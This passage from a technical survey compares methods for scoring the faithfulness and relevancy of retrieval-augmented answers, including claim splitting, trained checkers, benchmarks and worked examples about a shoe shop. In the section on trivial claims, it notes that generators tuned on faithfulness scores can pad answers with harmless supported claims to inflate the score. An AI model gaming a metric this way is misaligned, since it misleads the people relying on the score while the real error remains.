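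Liu and colleagues designed TriQua as a compromise. It extracts a core triple and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers, so the checker can evaluate them together and mark the part that is wrong. A triple with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m + 1$ units, so the sentence with the wrong year scores 2/3. On the biographies, TriQua's average error was 0.082, only slightly lower than RefChecker's 0.085 and VeriScore's 0.090. Marking the error is probably more useful in practice than the improvement in score.

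Other work focuses on the quality of the split. Metropolitansky and Larson introduced Claimify in 2025, along with three tests: whether the claims follow from the original text, whether each can be understood alone, and whether together they cover what the text asserts. *CREDENCE* (2026) adds that no two claims should be near-paraphrases, as the shop's statements 1 and 2 are. It also found that Semantic-F1, one of its scores for the quality of a split, differed by up to 0.14 depending on the splitting prompt.

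### Contradicted or merely unsupported: DeepEval

DeepEval's metric has the same name as the Ragas one and a very similar formula, but it penalises only contradictions. The current documentation, DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, calls every other claim "truthful". DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a port of the library to another programming language, spells out the verdicts: "yes" for supported claims, "no" for contradicted ones and "idk" for claims that the context doesn't mention. The score is

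$$\frac{\text{yes} + \text{idk}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The free exchange therefore passes, and the shop's reply gets 3/4, or 0.75, instead of 0.5. DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent on this point. According to its FAQ, only supported claims count towards the score, and a true claim missing from the context is unfaithful. That holds only if the developer turns on `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, which is off by default.

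The default is lenient when retrieval fails. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a developer writing as eyanpen describes a detailed technical answer whose retrieved context consisted of tables of contents. The judge marked all 20 claims "idk", and the answer scored a perfect 1.00 instead of the 0.00 it would have received with the stricter option. That option would also penalize some fair summaries, because the judge marked one "idk" when no passage stated it directly. The strict version still seems the better choice for a RAG application, which is meant to answer from the documents.

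DeepEval also extracts a list of facts from the context before making any comparison, and the developer can limit the list's length. A tight limit could raise the score by accident. If the list left out the 30-day rule, the 60 days in the shop's reply would contradict nothing, and the reply would score 1.0.

DeepEval now also offers a hybrid mode, in which a separate model called Jev gives each claim a probability. Claims above 0.65 count as truthful, those below 0.35 as contradictory, and those in between as borderline. Another mode skips claim extraction.

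### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues tested Ragas against human judgement on a dataset they called WikiEval. They picked 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question from each page's introduction and answered it with the introduction in its prompt. Each test then needed a worse alternative:

- For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered the question again without seeing the page.
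- For answer relevancy, it answered on instructions to be incomplete.
- For context relevance, Es and colleagues padded the introduction with sentences from linked pages.

Two annotators chose the better item in each pair. They agreed on about 95% of pairs for faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% for answer relevancy, and settled the rest by discussion. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the annotators' choice higher.

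Es and colleagues compared Ragas with two simpler prompts, all run on ChatGPT. Both prompts defined the quality being judged. With one, the model gave a score from 0 to 10, and with the other, it picked the better item.

| | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct choice | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

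Guessing would give 0.5, so the direct choice was useless here. That may be due more to the ChatGPT of 2023 than to the format. The 0–10 prompt was also at a disadvantage because Es and colleagues broke ties at random. A judge that ties on 40% of pairs and gets the rest right would score only $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ on average. Still, Ragas's lead on faithfulness is too large to be luck, even though with 50 pairs its true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%.

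The 0.95 on WikiEval measures how well Ragas picks the more faithful of two answers, not how accurate each score is. One answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page and had probably never read about the event, so much of what it wrote must have been vague or invented. A judge can rank such a pair correctly even when its scores for both answers are badly wrong.

If a judge overlooks half of all unsupported claims, it still gives the grounded answer 1.0, because all four of that answer's claims are supported. The other answer has one supported claim out of four, so its true score is 0.25, but on average the judge also accepts half of the three unsupported claims and reports 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The judge will still nearly always pick the right answer. For the shop's reply, however, it reports 0.75 on average when the true score is 0.5.

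In a live application, as in the shop example, Ragas has only one answer to score, the model had the context when it wrote that answer, and the error may be a single number. The WikiEval results are good evidence that Ragas can detect an answer written without the documents, but weak evidence that it can detect smaller errors.

### Lost context and claims the answer never made

The verdicts can only be as good as the extracted claims. If the model extracts "They have 60 days" from the reply, the checker must guess who has 60 days, and to do what. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports worse fragments, including "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet". The software presumably split a sentence about a poet from St. Louis after "St." No source will support that claim, so a correct answer loses a point.

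Yen worried mainly about a less visible error, in which the model that splits the text into claims also corrects it. Yen took 176 biographies of well-known people, changed a year in each, and used a small Qwen model to extract the claims. When the prompt included an instruction to correct facts that seemed wrong, 4.3% of claims contradicted the biography. Under five other prompts, including a neutral one and one in the style of FActScore, the rate was 0.2% to 0.5%. Even those rates are too high, because inspection showed that most of the claims flagged under the neutral and FActScore-style prompts were not corrections. The true rates for those two prompts were about one claim in 1,700 and one in 3,100, respectively.

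Such a correction hides the error that the metric is meant to find, though Yen did not measure the effect on final scores. It is unlikely to happen in the shop's case, because the model can't know the shop's returns policy from its training and the first Ragas prompt doesn't include the policy, so the model has no source for the 30 days. The risk is greater for applications that answer questions about famous people or events. A developer can mostly remove it by not prompting the model to check facts while it extracts claims.

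*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) goes further and has the model copy claims word for word. This stops the model from silently correcting them, but presumably leaves the pronouns in. Adding context can make claims more self-contained, but it can also introduce new information. When Liu and colleagues compared three methods on the long GPT-4 answers, VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained, but sometimes because it had added information that wasn't in the text.

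How common these faults are depends on the text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, 13 needed surrounding context to make sense, and the extraction had missed three. In the *TriQua* experiments, fewer than 1% of the claims from biographies failed to follow from the text. For long GPT-4 answers on more abstract subjects, such as psychology and virology, the share rose to 7–9% for RefChecker, 3–4% for VeriScore and 1.5–2% for TriQua. These judgements came from two language models, and Liu and colleagues call them noisy, but the order of the three methods was the same with both models.

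Leaving a compound claim whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the model tended to accept multi-part statements when the evidence supported only part of them. For example, "Sale items can be exchanged within 60 days" might pass because the policy confirms that sale items can be exchanged, even if it doesn't support the 60-day window.

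### Trivial claims and grave errors

Even a perfect split leaves the problem that the score is an average. If a generator adds $k$ supported claims to an answer with $s$ supported claims out of $n$, the score becomes

$$\frac{s + k}{n + k}$$

Suppose the shop's assistant adds six harmless statements from the policy, such as "Sale items are covered by our returns policy." The score rises from 0.5 to $(2+6)/(4+6) = 0.8$, even though the answer still gives the wrong deadline.

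Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can score above 80% on FActScore-type metrics while conveying almost nothing. Their remedy is to choose which claims to count. Each claim $c$ gets a weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is a list of things that are true of nearly every subject, for instance that a person exists. A claim with a probability of 0.99 given the list has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, and calculates the supported share from those. Ten paraphrases of "Biden is a human" would add next to nothing.

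Few applications pad their answers on purpose, but using the faithfulness score to tune the generator can encourage padding, because padding is an easy way to raise the score.

Errors in the main point are a more common problem. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) started with answers to 6,733 questions and used a language model to make two altered versions of each answer, one with the most important fact removed and one with it made false. In one false version, Geronimo is a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore, run with GPT-4o, hardly changed when the key fact was missing and fell by only about 5–7% when it was false.

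Answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers the score by about 4.5 points out of 100. A missing fact doesn't lower the score, because only claims in the answer are checked.

Wanner and colleagues have a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, then calculate the share of vital claims that are supported. Answers contain about four vital claims, so a single false one lowers the score by nearly a quarter. They also propose a simple check that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. These measures detected the altered facts more reliably than FActScore.

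However, a claim can matter to the reader even if it isn't central to the question. The shop's customer asked about refunds, so a model might well label the two claims about refunds and exchanges "vital" and the deadline "okay". The reply would then score 1.0 despite the wrong deadline. A developer who knows which mistakes are most serious should probably list them in the labelling prompt.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a claim more weight the more reference answers mention it, which isn't possible in an application without reference answers. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) grades errors instead of claims, sorting contradictions into major ones, such as wrong numbers, and minor ones, such as loose wording. It has a second model re-check every contradiction, and it reports counts where other papers report an average. For the shop's reply, "one major contradiction" would be more useful than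 a score of 0.5.

The strictest solution is to fail an answer if any claim fails, as *Averaging Bias* (2026) does when it derives a verdict on a sentence from its parts. Supported claims then can't offset an unsupported one, but each claim gives the checker another chance to fail a correct answer by mistake. If the checker correctly accepts a supported claim 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with eight supported claims passes only $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of the time.

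On ClearFacts, a collection of short statements with evidence attached, Liu and colleagues found that one rejected part could cause a whole statement to be rejected. Three methods that split statements into parts, TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker, reached F1 scores of 85.9, 83.6 and 81.1. The same Qwen model reached 86.2 when given each statement whole. With a smaller Qwen model, the advantage of not splitting grew to about four points over TriQua, mainly because the split versions rejected too many supported statements.

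## Scoring factual consistency in one reading, and with small trained checkers

In claim-by-claim scoring, splitting the answer badly can lead to the wrong final verdict even when the checker judges every sub-claim correctly, according to *Reasoning-CV* (2025). A judge can instead compare the whole answer with the passages directly. This task is simple enough that a small model trained for it can often replace a large one.

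### Whole answers, sentences and spans

In the simplest version, the judge reads the passages and the whole answer and returns one score. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring five qualities from 0 to 100 with a separate prompt for each. The quality closest to faithfulness was "contextual coherence", or whether the answer follows from the passages without contradicting them. Running all five prompts was about five times faster than RAGChecker, which extracts claims and checks each one.

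Over 4,719 biomedical questions and six systems, contextual coherence and RAGChecker's faithfulness score correlated only weakly (0.30). This may be partly because RAGChecker gave about two-thirds of the answers a perfect score, so its scores varied little. Muhamed had no human labels, so it isn't clear which score was more accurate.

A judge can also score each sentence separately. In the shoe shop's reply, the first two sentences would pass and the third ("You have 60 days, and the exchange is free") would fail. The developer then has to combine the verdicts. Taking the lowest gives 0, and taking the average gives 0.67. The lowest is stricter, but *Averaging Bias* found that when people give a whole summary one label, their label is closer to the average.

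In the most detailed option, the judge returns the exact unsupported words, here "60 days" and "the exchange is free". Human annotators marked such words in RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 model responses, and the median marked span is five tokens long, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026).

RAGTruth's official measure, which *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) also uses, compares spans character by character. Precision is the share of the judge's marked characters that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the judge marked. Suppose the annotators marked "60 days" (7 characters) and the judge marked "You have 60 days" (16 characters). Precision is 7/16, recall is 1, and

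$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.44 \times 1}{0.44 + 1} = 0.61$$

The judge found the right error but lost more than a third of the score because the span it marked was too wide. The extra width would hardly bother a human reviewer who only needs to know where to look. *SOPO* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mark spans, using this kind of F1 as the reward. For an answer without errors, the model earned the full reward only if it marked nothing.

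### The TREC support prompt

The 2024 RAG track at TREC, a long-running US evaluation conference for retrieval systems, required every answer to be a list of sentences, each citing its source passages. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge 45 submissions on 36 topics, one sentence and one cited passage at a time.

The prompt opens with a warning that answers may read fluently and still contain slight inaccuracies. It suggests a test, which is whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" in front of the statement, and tells the judge to check all of the information. The judge then picks one of three labels and gives no explanation:

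- Full Support, if the citation supports all of the information in the statement (weight 1).
- Partial Support, if it supports some parts and others are missing (weight 0.5).
- No Support, if it supports no part of the statement (weight 0).

A sentence without a citation automatically counts as No Support. Let $s_i$ be the weight for sentence $i$, $n$ the number of sentences and $c$ the number that have a citation. Then

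$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{c}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{n}$$

Thakur and colleagues give the example of an answer with three sentences. The cited passage partially supports the first sentence, another passage fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.5$$

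The uncited sentence lowers recall but leaves precision alone. If every sentence has a citation, the two scores are equal.

In principle, precision also penalises answers that cite too much, but the budget covered only the first citation of each sentence, so extra citations did not lower the score. Judging a sentence against one passage also puts sentences that combine two passages at a disadvantage. If one passage gives the exchange rule and another the deadline, a sentence that correctly states both can get no more than Partial Support from either. Showing the judge all the cited passages together would solve this, but Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time.

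The prompt has two other gaps. It doesn't include the user's question, which the judge needs to make sense of a sentence like "No." It also has no label for contradictions, so "Sale items can be exchanged within 60 days" would probably get Partial Support, the same as a sentence with a harmless extra detail. Still, the prompt suits applications that show citations to their users, because it checks the cited source that a user would open. It can't replace human judgement, since GPT-4o matched the labels of people working from scratch only 56% of the time.

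### One reading against claim-by-claim scoring

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of claim-by-claim and whole-answer judging. Four judges labelled answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text. One prompt told the judge to list the answer's claims and check each of them, while the other told it to apply a general rubric to the whole answer without splitting it. Both prompts took a single call, and each dataset had 400 answers. The bad answers in one dataset were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, and those in another left out half of the reference's content.

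| Judge | Contradictions, claim by claim | Contradictions, whole answer | Omissions, claim by claim | Omissions, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 69.8% |

When the judges checked answers claim by claim, they often accepted incomplete ones as fully supported because, like FActScore, they checked only the claims the answer made. When Zhang had three of the judges list the claims in the reference instead and check whether the answer covered each one, accuracy on omissions rose to between 87% and 98%. On contradictions, claim-by-claim judging was at least as good for every judge, and clearly better for Sonnet and Gemini.

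Faithfulness scoring is more like the contradictions test. The answer "Sale items can only be exchanged" is incomplete, but the policy fully supports it, so it should get full marks for faithfulness. Whole-answer judging's large advantage on omissions therefore matters for completeness scores, not faithfulness scores. The labels were also artificial, because the supported answers were copies of the reference and the incomplete ones came from a mechanical cut. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, with a looser standard for completeness, claim-by-claim judging did better than whole-answer judging for every judge.

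The difference seems to shrink when the text is already short. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 12 datasets of claims with source documents, first with the original claims and then after GPT-4.1 had split them further. Splitting raised the average scores of nine models and lowered that of GPT-5.2, in each case by no more than half a point. This fits the earlier TriQua result, in which a large Qwen model did about equally well on whole statements and on their parts.

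There is less evidence for long answers. Ragas clearly beat a 0–10 rating on WikiEval, but the judge was the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Scoring in one reading is probably good enough for answers of two or three sentences, and for a first pass over a large log. Claim-by-claim scoring seems worth the extra computation when answers are long, or when someone has to find and fix the error.

### Checkers trained for the task

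A trained checker makes the same comparison as a prompted judge, but its developers have fine-tuned it on examples of supported and unsupported text.

| Checker | Input | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Passage and sentence | Probabilities of support, contradiction and neither | Usually under 1 billion |
| MiniCheck | Document and claim | Supported or not | Under 1 billion, or 7 billion |
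| HHEM | Source and whole answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Small |
| Lynx | Question, passages and answer | Pass or fail, with reasoning | 8 or 70 billion |
| FaithLens | Document and claim | Supported or not, with an explanation | 8 billion |
| HalluGuard | Document and claim | Supported or not, with a justification | 4 billion |

Entailment models are the oldest kind of small trained checker. They learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled, and many can read only short inputs. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* cut each source to 400 words to fit one such model's limit of 512 tokens. If the shop's 30-day rule started at the 500th word, it would be cut. A later checker, AlignScore, was trained on a broader set of 4.7 million examples from seven tasks.

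MiniCheck needed far fewer training examples because a larger model wrote them for the purpose. According to Si and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 35,000 examples generated with Llama 3.1 405B.

HHEM comes from Vectara, which sells retrieval software. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) groups HHEM with detectors that judge only whole answers and so can't show where an error is. Vectara also runs a leaderboard of how often language models add unsupported content to summaries. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while the older GPT-4.1 had 5.6%. These rates include the checker's false alarms, as any judge's would.

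Lynx is a fine-tuned Llama model with open weights. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes it as outperforming GPT-4o. The paper also mentions Granite Guardian 3.3, a similar model from IBM that answers yes or no and can write out its reasoning first.

FaithLens and HalluGuard belong to a newer group of checkers that learn to reason from larger models. To train FaithLens, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for claims from public datasets. They discarded examples that had a wrong verdict, added little variety, or had an explanation that didn't make a small model more confident of the right label. This filtering reduced the set from 52,000 examples to 28,000. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it one point each for a correct verdict, an explanation that led an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama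 to the correct verdict, and the right format. Without the filtering, the average score fell from 86.4 to 81.2.

To train HalluGuard, a 4-billion-parameter checker, Bergeron and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 86,024 web documents in various styles and make up one claim for each. Half of the claims were supported by the document, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter added information that wasn't in it. They then had a large and a very small Qwen model judge every claim, and trained HalluGuard to prefer the large model's responses. Training raised its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%, but only from 83.7% to 84.0% on the RAGTruth portion, which is the closest to a RAG application.

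Si and colleagues report that 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with FaithLens, on a graphics processor rented at $0.80 an hour, and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. That is about 0.008 cents per check for FaithLens and 1.3 cents for GPT-5.2. The comparison assumes that the processor is always busy. Renting it around the clock costs about $576 a month, so GPT-5.2 would be cheaper for an application with fewer than about 45,000 checks a month. FaithLens is also slower than a checker of the same size that returns only a label, because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

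Confidentiality is another reason, besides cost, to run a checker locally. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built a research assistant for groups with unpublished papers. They chose a small version of MiniCheck because a hosted judge would have required sending those groups' questions and answers to another company.

### The benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact, on which Snowflake tested the TruLens prompt, is the most common test for these checkers. Each of its claims comes with a source document and a human label. Its 11 datasets cover summaries, dialogue and RAG answers, and one is drawn from RAGTruth. Some of the others are much harder than the average score suggests. *GauntletScore* reports that the leaderboard's best score on the CNN news summaries is 76.45, and the six systems with the highest overall averages score only 63.9 to 67.8 there.

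RAGTruth covers question answering, news summaries and data-to-text, in which a model describes structured data in prose. Its errors occurred naturally, but they come from only six models, all from 2023. Later re-annotation found many errors missing from the original labels. FaithBench (2025) contains human-labelled summaries from more recent models and focuses on cases where existing checkers disagreed. This selection makes scores low by design, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary answers.

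Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+ because existing RAG benchmarks had short contexts. It has 3,224 answers from three models. Its contexts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's question-answering contexts, and the longest is 94,000. To find more errors, Chen and colleagues picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so errors are probably more common in TRIVIA+ than in normal use.

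A checker's score on errors written on request can overstate how well it detects natural ones. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. The same method reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors are natural.

### Results for large models and small checkers

The two main sets of results on LLM-AggreFact use different versions of it. Bergeron and colleagues report balanced accuracy on the original. Si and colleagues use a version with ambiguous and mislabelled items removed, and add HoVer, a set of claims that require combining several facts. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

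| Model | Original, balanced accuracy | Cleaned plus HoVer, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion) | – | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 77.4 | 80.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| HalluGuard (4 billion) | 75.7 | – |
| AlignScore (355 million) | – | 75.6 |

Figures from different columns aren't comparable, but in both columns a small checker matches or beats much larger models of its time. The 0.3-point difference between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to show which is better. The small checkers have an advantage on this benchmark because they were trained for its task, checking a single claim against an attached document.

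Results on whole answers are similar, but a single score leaves out more. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models", which return a label and its probability without writing any text, on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. The five included Jev, the model behind DeepEval's hybrid mode, and one from Perplexity. The middle columns below show what the measured error rates would produce on 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsupported.

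| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported answers caught, of 100 | Supported answers wrongly flagged, of 900 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's model | 82.7% | 69 | 29 | $0.09 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 79 | 130 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 94 | 259 | $10.97 |

The three are tied on balanced accuracy, but they would behave very differently in use. A developer who blocks every flagged answer would block 259 good ones with GPT-6 Sol, and would let 31 bad ones through with Perplexity's model. Blocking good answers is probably preferable for a medical application, and letting bad ones through is perhaps preferable for the shoe shop. The other three decision models scored between 64% and 76%, so a cheap, fast model isn't necessarily a good checker.

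Liu and colleagues also tried a cascade in which Perplexity's model judged most cases and Jev judged those where that model had the lowest confidence. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a few per cent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the share of cases to send to Jev using the same test data, but the result was at most half a point lower when they checked it on held-out data.

Long contexts remain difficult. The best method on TRIVIA+, a plain prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of only 0.694. The next table shows how that judge and the fine-tuned Mistral model performed at different context lengths.

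| Context length | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.621 | 0.504 |

The small model was competitive until the contexts became long. Part of the drop might come from a different mix of questions, since F1 also depends on how common errors are in each group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and newer ones may well handle these lengths better. Still, five retrieved chunks can easily exceed 5,000 characters, so a developer who chooses a small checker based on its LLM-AggreFact score should test it on contexts of that size.

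### MiniCheck on three tasks

Before using MiniCheck to score their research assistant, Fischer and colleagues tested it on 120 responses from RAGTruth. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{sup}} > s_{\text{unsup}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{sup}} = s_{\text{unsup}})$$

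A checker that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every supported response above every unsupported one gets 1. If two supported responses score 0.9 and 0.7, and two unsupported ones score 0.8 and 0.2, the supported response scores higher in three of the four supported-unsupported pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

MiniCheck scored 0.950 on question answering, but only 0.708 on summaries and 0.723 on data-to-text. All three scores passed the minimum of 0.70 that Fischer and colleagues had set, yet a checker that scores 0.708 puts nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Fischer and colleagues treat the test as valid only for question answering, which is what their assistant does. If the 120 responses were spread evenly across the tasks, each task had only 40, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a gap of more than 0.2 is unlikely to be chance.

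The reason for the gap isn't known. Data-to-text sources are structured records, which may be unfamiliar to a model trained on prose documents, but that wouldn't explain the result on news summaries. A checker also doesn't necessarily fail outside the task it was trained on. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter detector's F1 on RAGTruth's data-to-text responses rose from 72.2 to 81.4 after extra training on question answering alone.

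AUROC also doesn't measure how well a checker works at a particular pass mark. If a checker gave every supported answer 0.3 and every unsupported one 0.2, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a pass mark of 0.5 would reject every answer. A developer who adopts a checker because of its AUROC still has to choose a pass mark, preferably using labelled answers from the same application.

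## Scoring whether an answer addresses the question

An answer can pass every faithfulness check and still be useless to the person who asked. If the shoe shop's assistant had replied, "Unworn items may be returned or exchanged within 30 days", it would have quoted the policy word for word without telling the customer whether sale shoes qualify for a refund. An answer-relevancy score should detect this. The common tools calculate relevancy in quite different ways, and most of their scores are harder to interpret than faithfulness scores.

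### Guessing the question from the answer

Ragas works backwards. A language model reads the answer without the customer's question and writes a question that the answer would fit. The instruction that Es and colleagues used in 2023 was a single line, "Generate a question for the given answer." An embedding model then turns both questions into lists of numbers, and a script measures how similar the lists are. The current version, described in Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, writes three questions by default and averages the results:

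$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(e_i, e_q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i \cdot e_q}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_q\|}$$

Here $e_q$ is the embedding of the real question and $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated question. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. It can in theory fall to −1, though scores usually lie between 0 and 1. The method is based on the idea that if an answer addresses a question, a reader could probably reconstruct the question from the answer alone.

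The model might write the questions below for the shop's reply ("No. Sale items can only be exchanged. You have 60 days, and the exchange is free."). The similarity scores are invented.

| Generated question | Invented similarity to "Can I get my money back for sale shoes?" |
|---|---|
| Can I get a refund on sale items? | 0.90 |
| How long do I have to exchange a sale item? | 0.66 |
| Do I have to pay to exchange a sale item? | 0.69 |

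$$\text{AR} = \frac{0.90 + 0.66 + 0.69}{3} = 0.75$$

The deadline and the free exchange lower the score because they lead the model to generate questions that the customer didn't ask. Both details are unsupported, but that doesn't affect the score, and a correct "30 days" would have had the same effect. The false reply "Yes, you can get a full refund on sale shoes" would probably score higher, since all three generated questions would be about refunds. The score also depends on chance, since the original reply would score about 0.90 if the model happened to write three refund questions for it.

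### No fixed meaning for 0.8

Even a faultless answer doesn't reach 1. In an example from the Ragas documentation, the question is when the first Super Bowl was held, and a short sentence giving the date scores 0.917. That answer would fail if the pass mark were 0.95.

The scale also depends on the embedding model. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) tested Ragas at Ericsson on 715 questions about mobile-network standards. Ragas's scores had conflicted with those of human experts, so the team modified the software to show its intermediate steps. They also tried several embedding models, including two they had trained further on telecoms text. In every row below, Mistral 7B, a small language model, both wrote the answers and did the judging.

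| Embedding model | Answer relevancy, right passage retrieved | Answer relevancy, wrong passage retrieved | Faithfulness, right passage retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Embedder | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| BGE | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| LLM-Embedder, telecoms version | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| BGE, telecoms version | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Changing the embedding model moved the average relevancy score by up to 0.35, while retrieving the wrong passage moved it by at most 0.05. The small effect of a wrong passage isn't necessarily a fault, because an answer based on it can still be on topic. The sensitivity to the embedding model is harder to justify. These models also retrieved the passages, so the rows cover slightly different questions, but that can't explain a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 when faithfulness stayed at 0.91.

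Roychowdhury and colleagues found that some generated questions were wrong and others were trivial paraphrases. They concluded that answer relevancy was relatively unreliable to interpret, and that faithfulness agreed better with the experts. Newer models probably write better questions than the ones they used, but the scale would still be a problem because the score is based on cosine similarity. They point out that with many embedding models, even two random sentences can have a high similarity.

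A score of 0.8 may therefore be good with one embedding model and poor with another. Developers can check this with little effort by scoring each answer against a different customer's question. If those mismatched pairs average 0.75, 0.8 is near the bottom of the usable range. Developers who change the embedding model should repeat this check and set a new pass mark.

### Counting the relevant statements

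The metric in DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* needs no embeddings. A language model splits the answer into statements and then decides whether each one is relevant to the question:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{relevant statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

A score of 0.8 now means that four in five statements were on topic, but the judge still has to decide what counts as on topic. The shop's reply yields the same four statements as before. The two about refunds and exchanges are clearly relevant. A strict judge would reject the two about the deadline and the cost and give the reply 0.5, while a lenient one would accept them and give it 1.0. According to DeepEval, introductory remarks and caveats also lower the score, even when the core of the answer is right, so a medical or legal assistant would lose points for adding necessary warnings.

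Similar tools treat doubtful statements differently. Mastra's *Answer relevancy scorer* gives an "unsure" verdict a weight of 0.3 by default, whereas a scorer from AX Foundry counts ambiguous statements as fully relevant unless the developer changes a setting. If a judge accepts two of the shop's statements and is unsure about the other two, the scores are

$$\frac{2 + 2 \times 0.3}{4} = 0.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 + 2}{4} = 1.0$$

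A low score can result from a problem with the retriever. DeepEval's documentation says that it points to the generator instead, because the metric doesn't use the retrieved passages, but that doesn't follow. A generator that accurately summarises the wrong passages will produce an irrelevant answer, as Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* notes. If the retriever had returned the shop's delivery terms, even a perfect generator could not have answered the question about refunds.

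### Half-answers and refusals

Suppose the customer asks, "Can I get my money back for sale shoes, and if not, how long do I have to exchange them?" and the assistant replies, "Sale items can't be refunded." DeepEval's formula gives this reply a perfect 1.0 because its only statement is relevant. The formula doesn't account for the unanswered question about exchanges.

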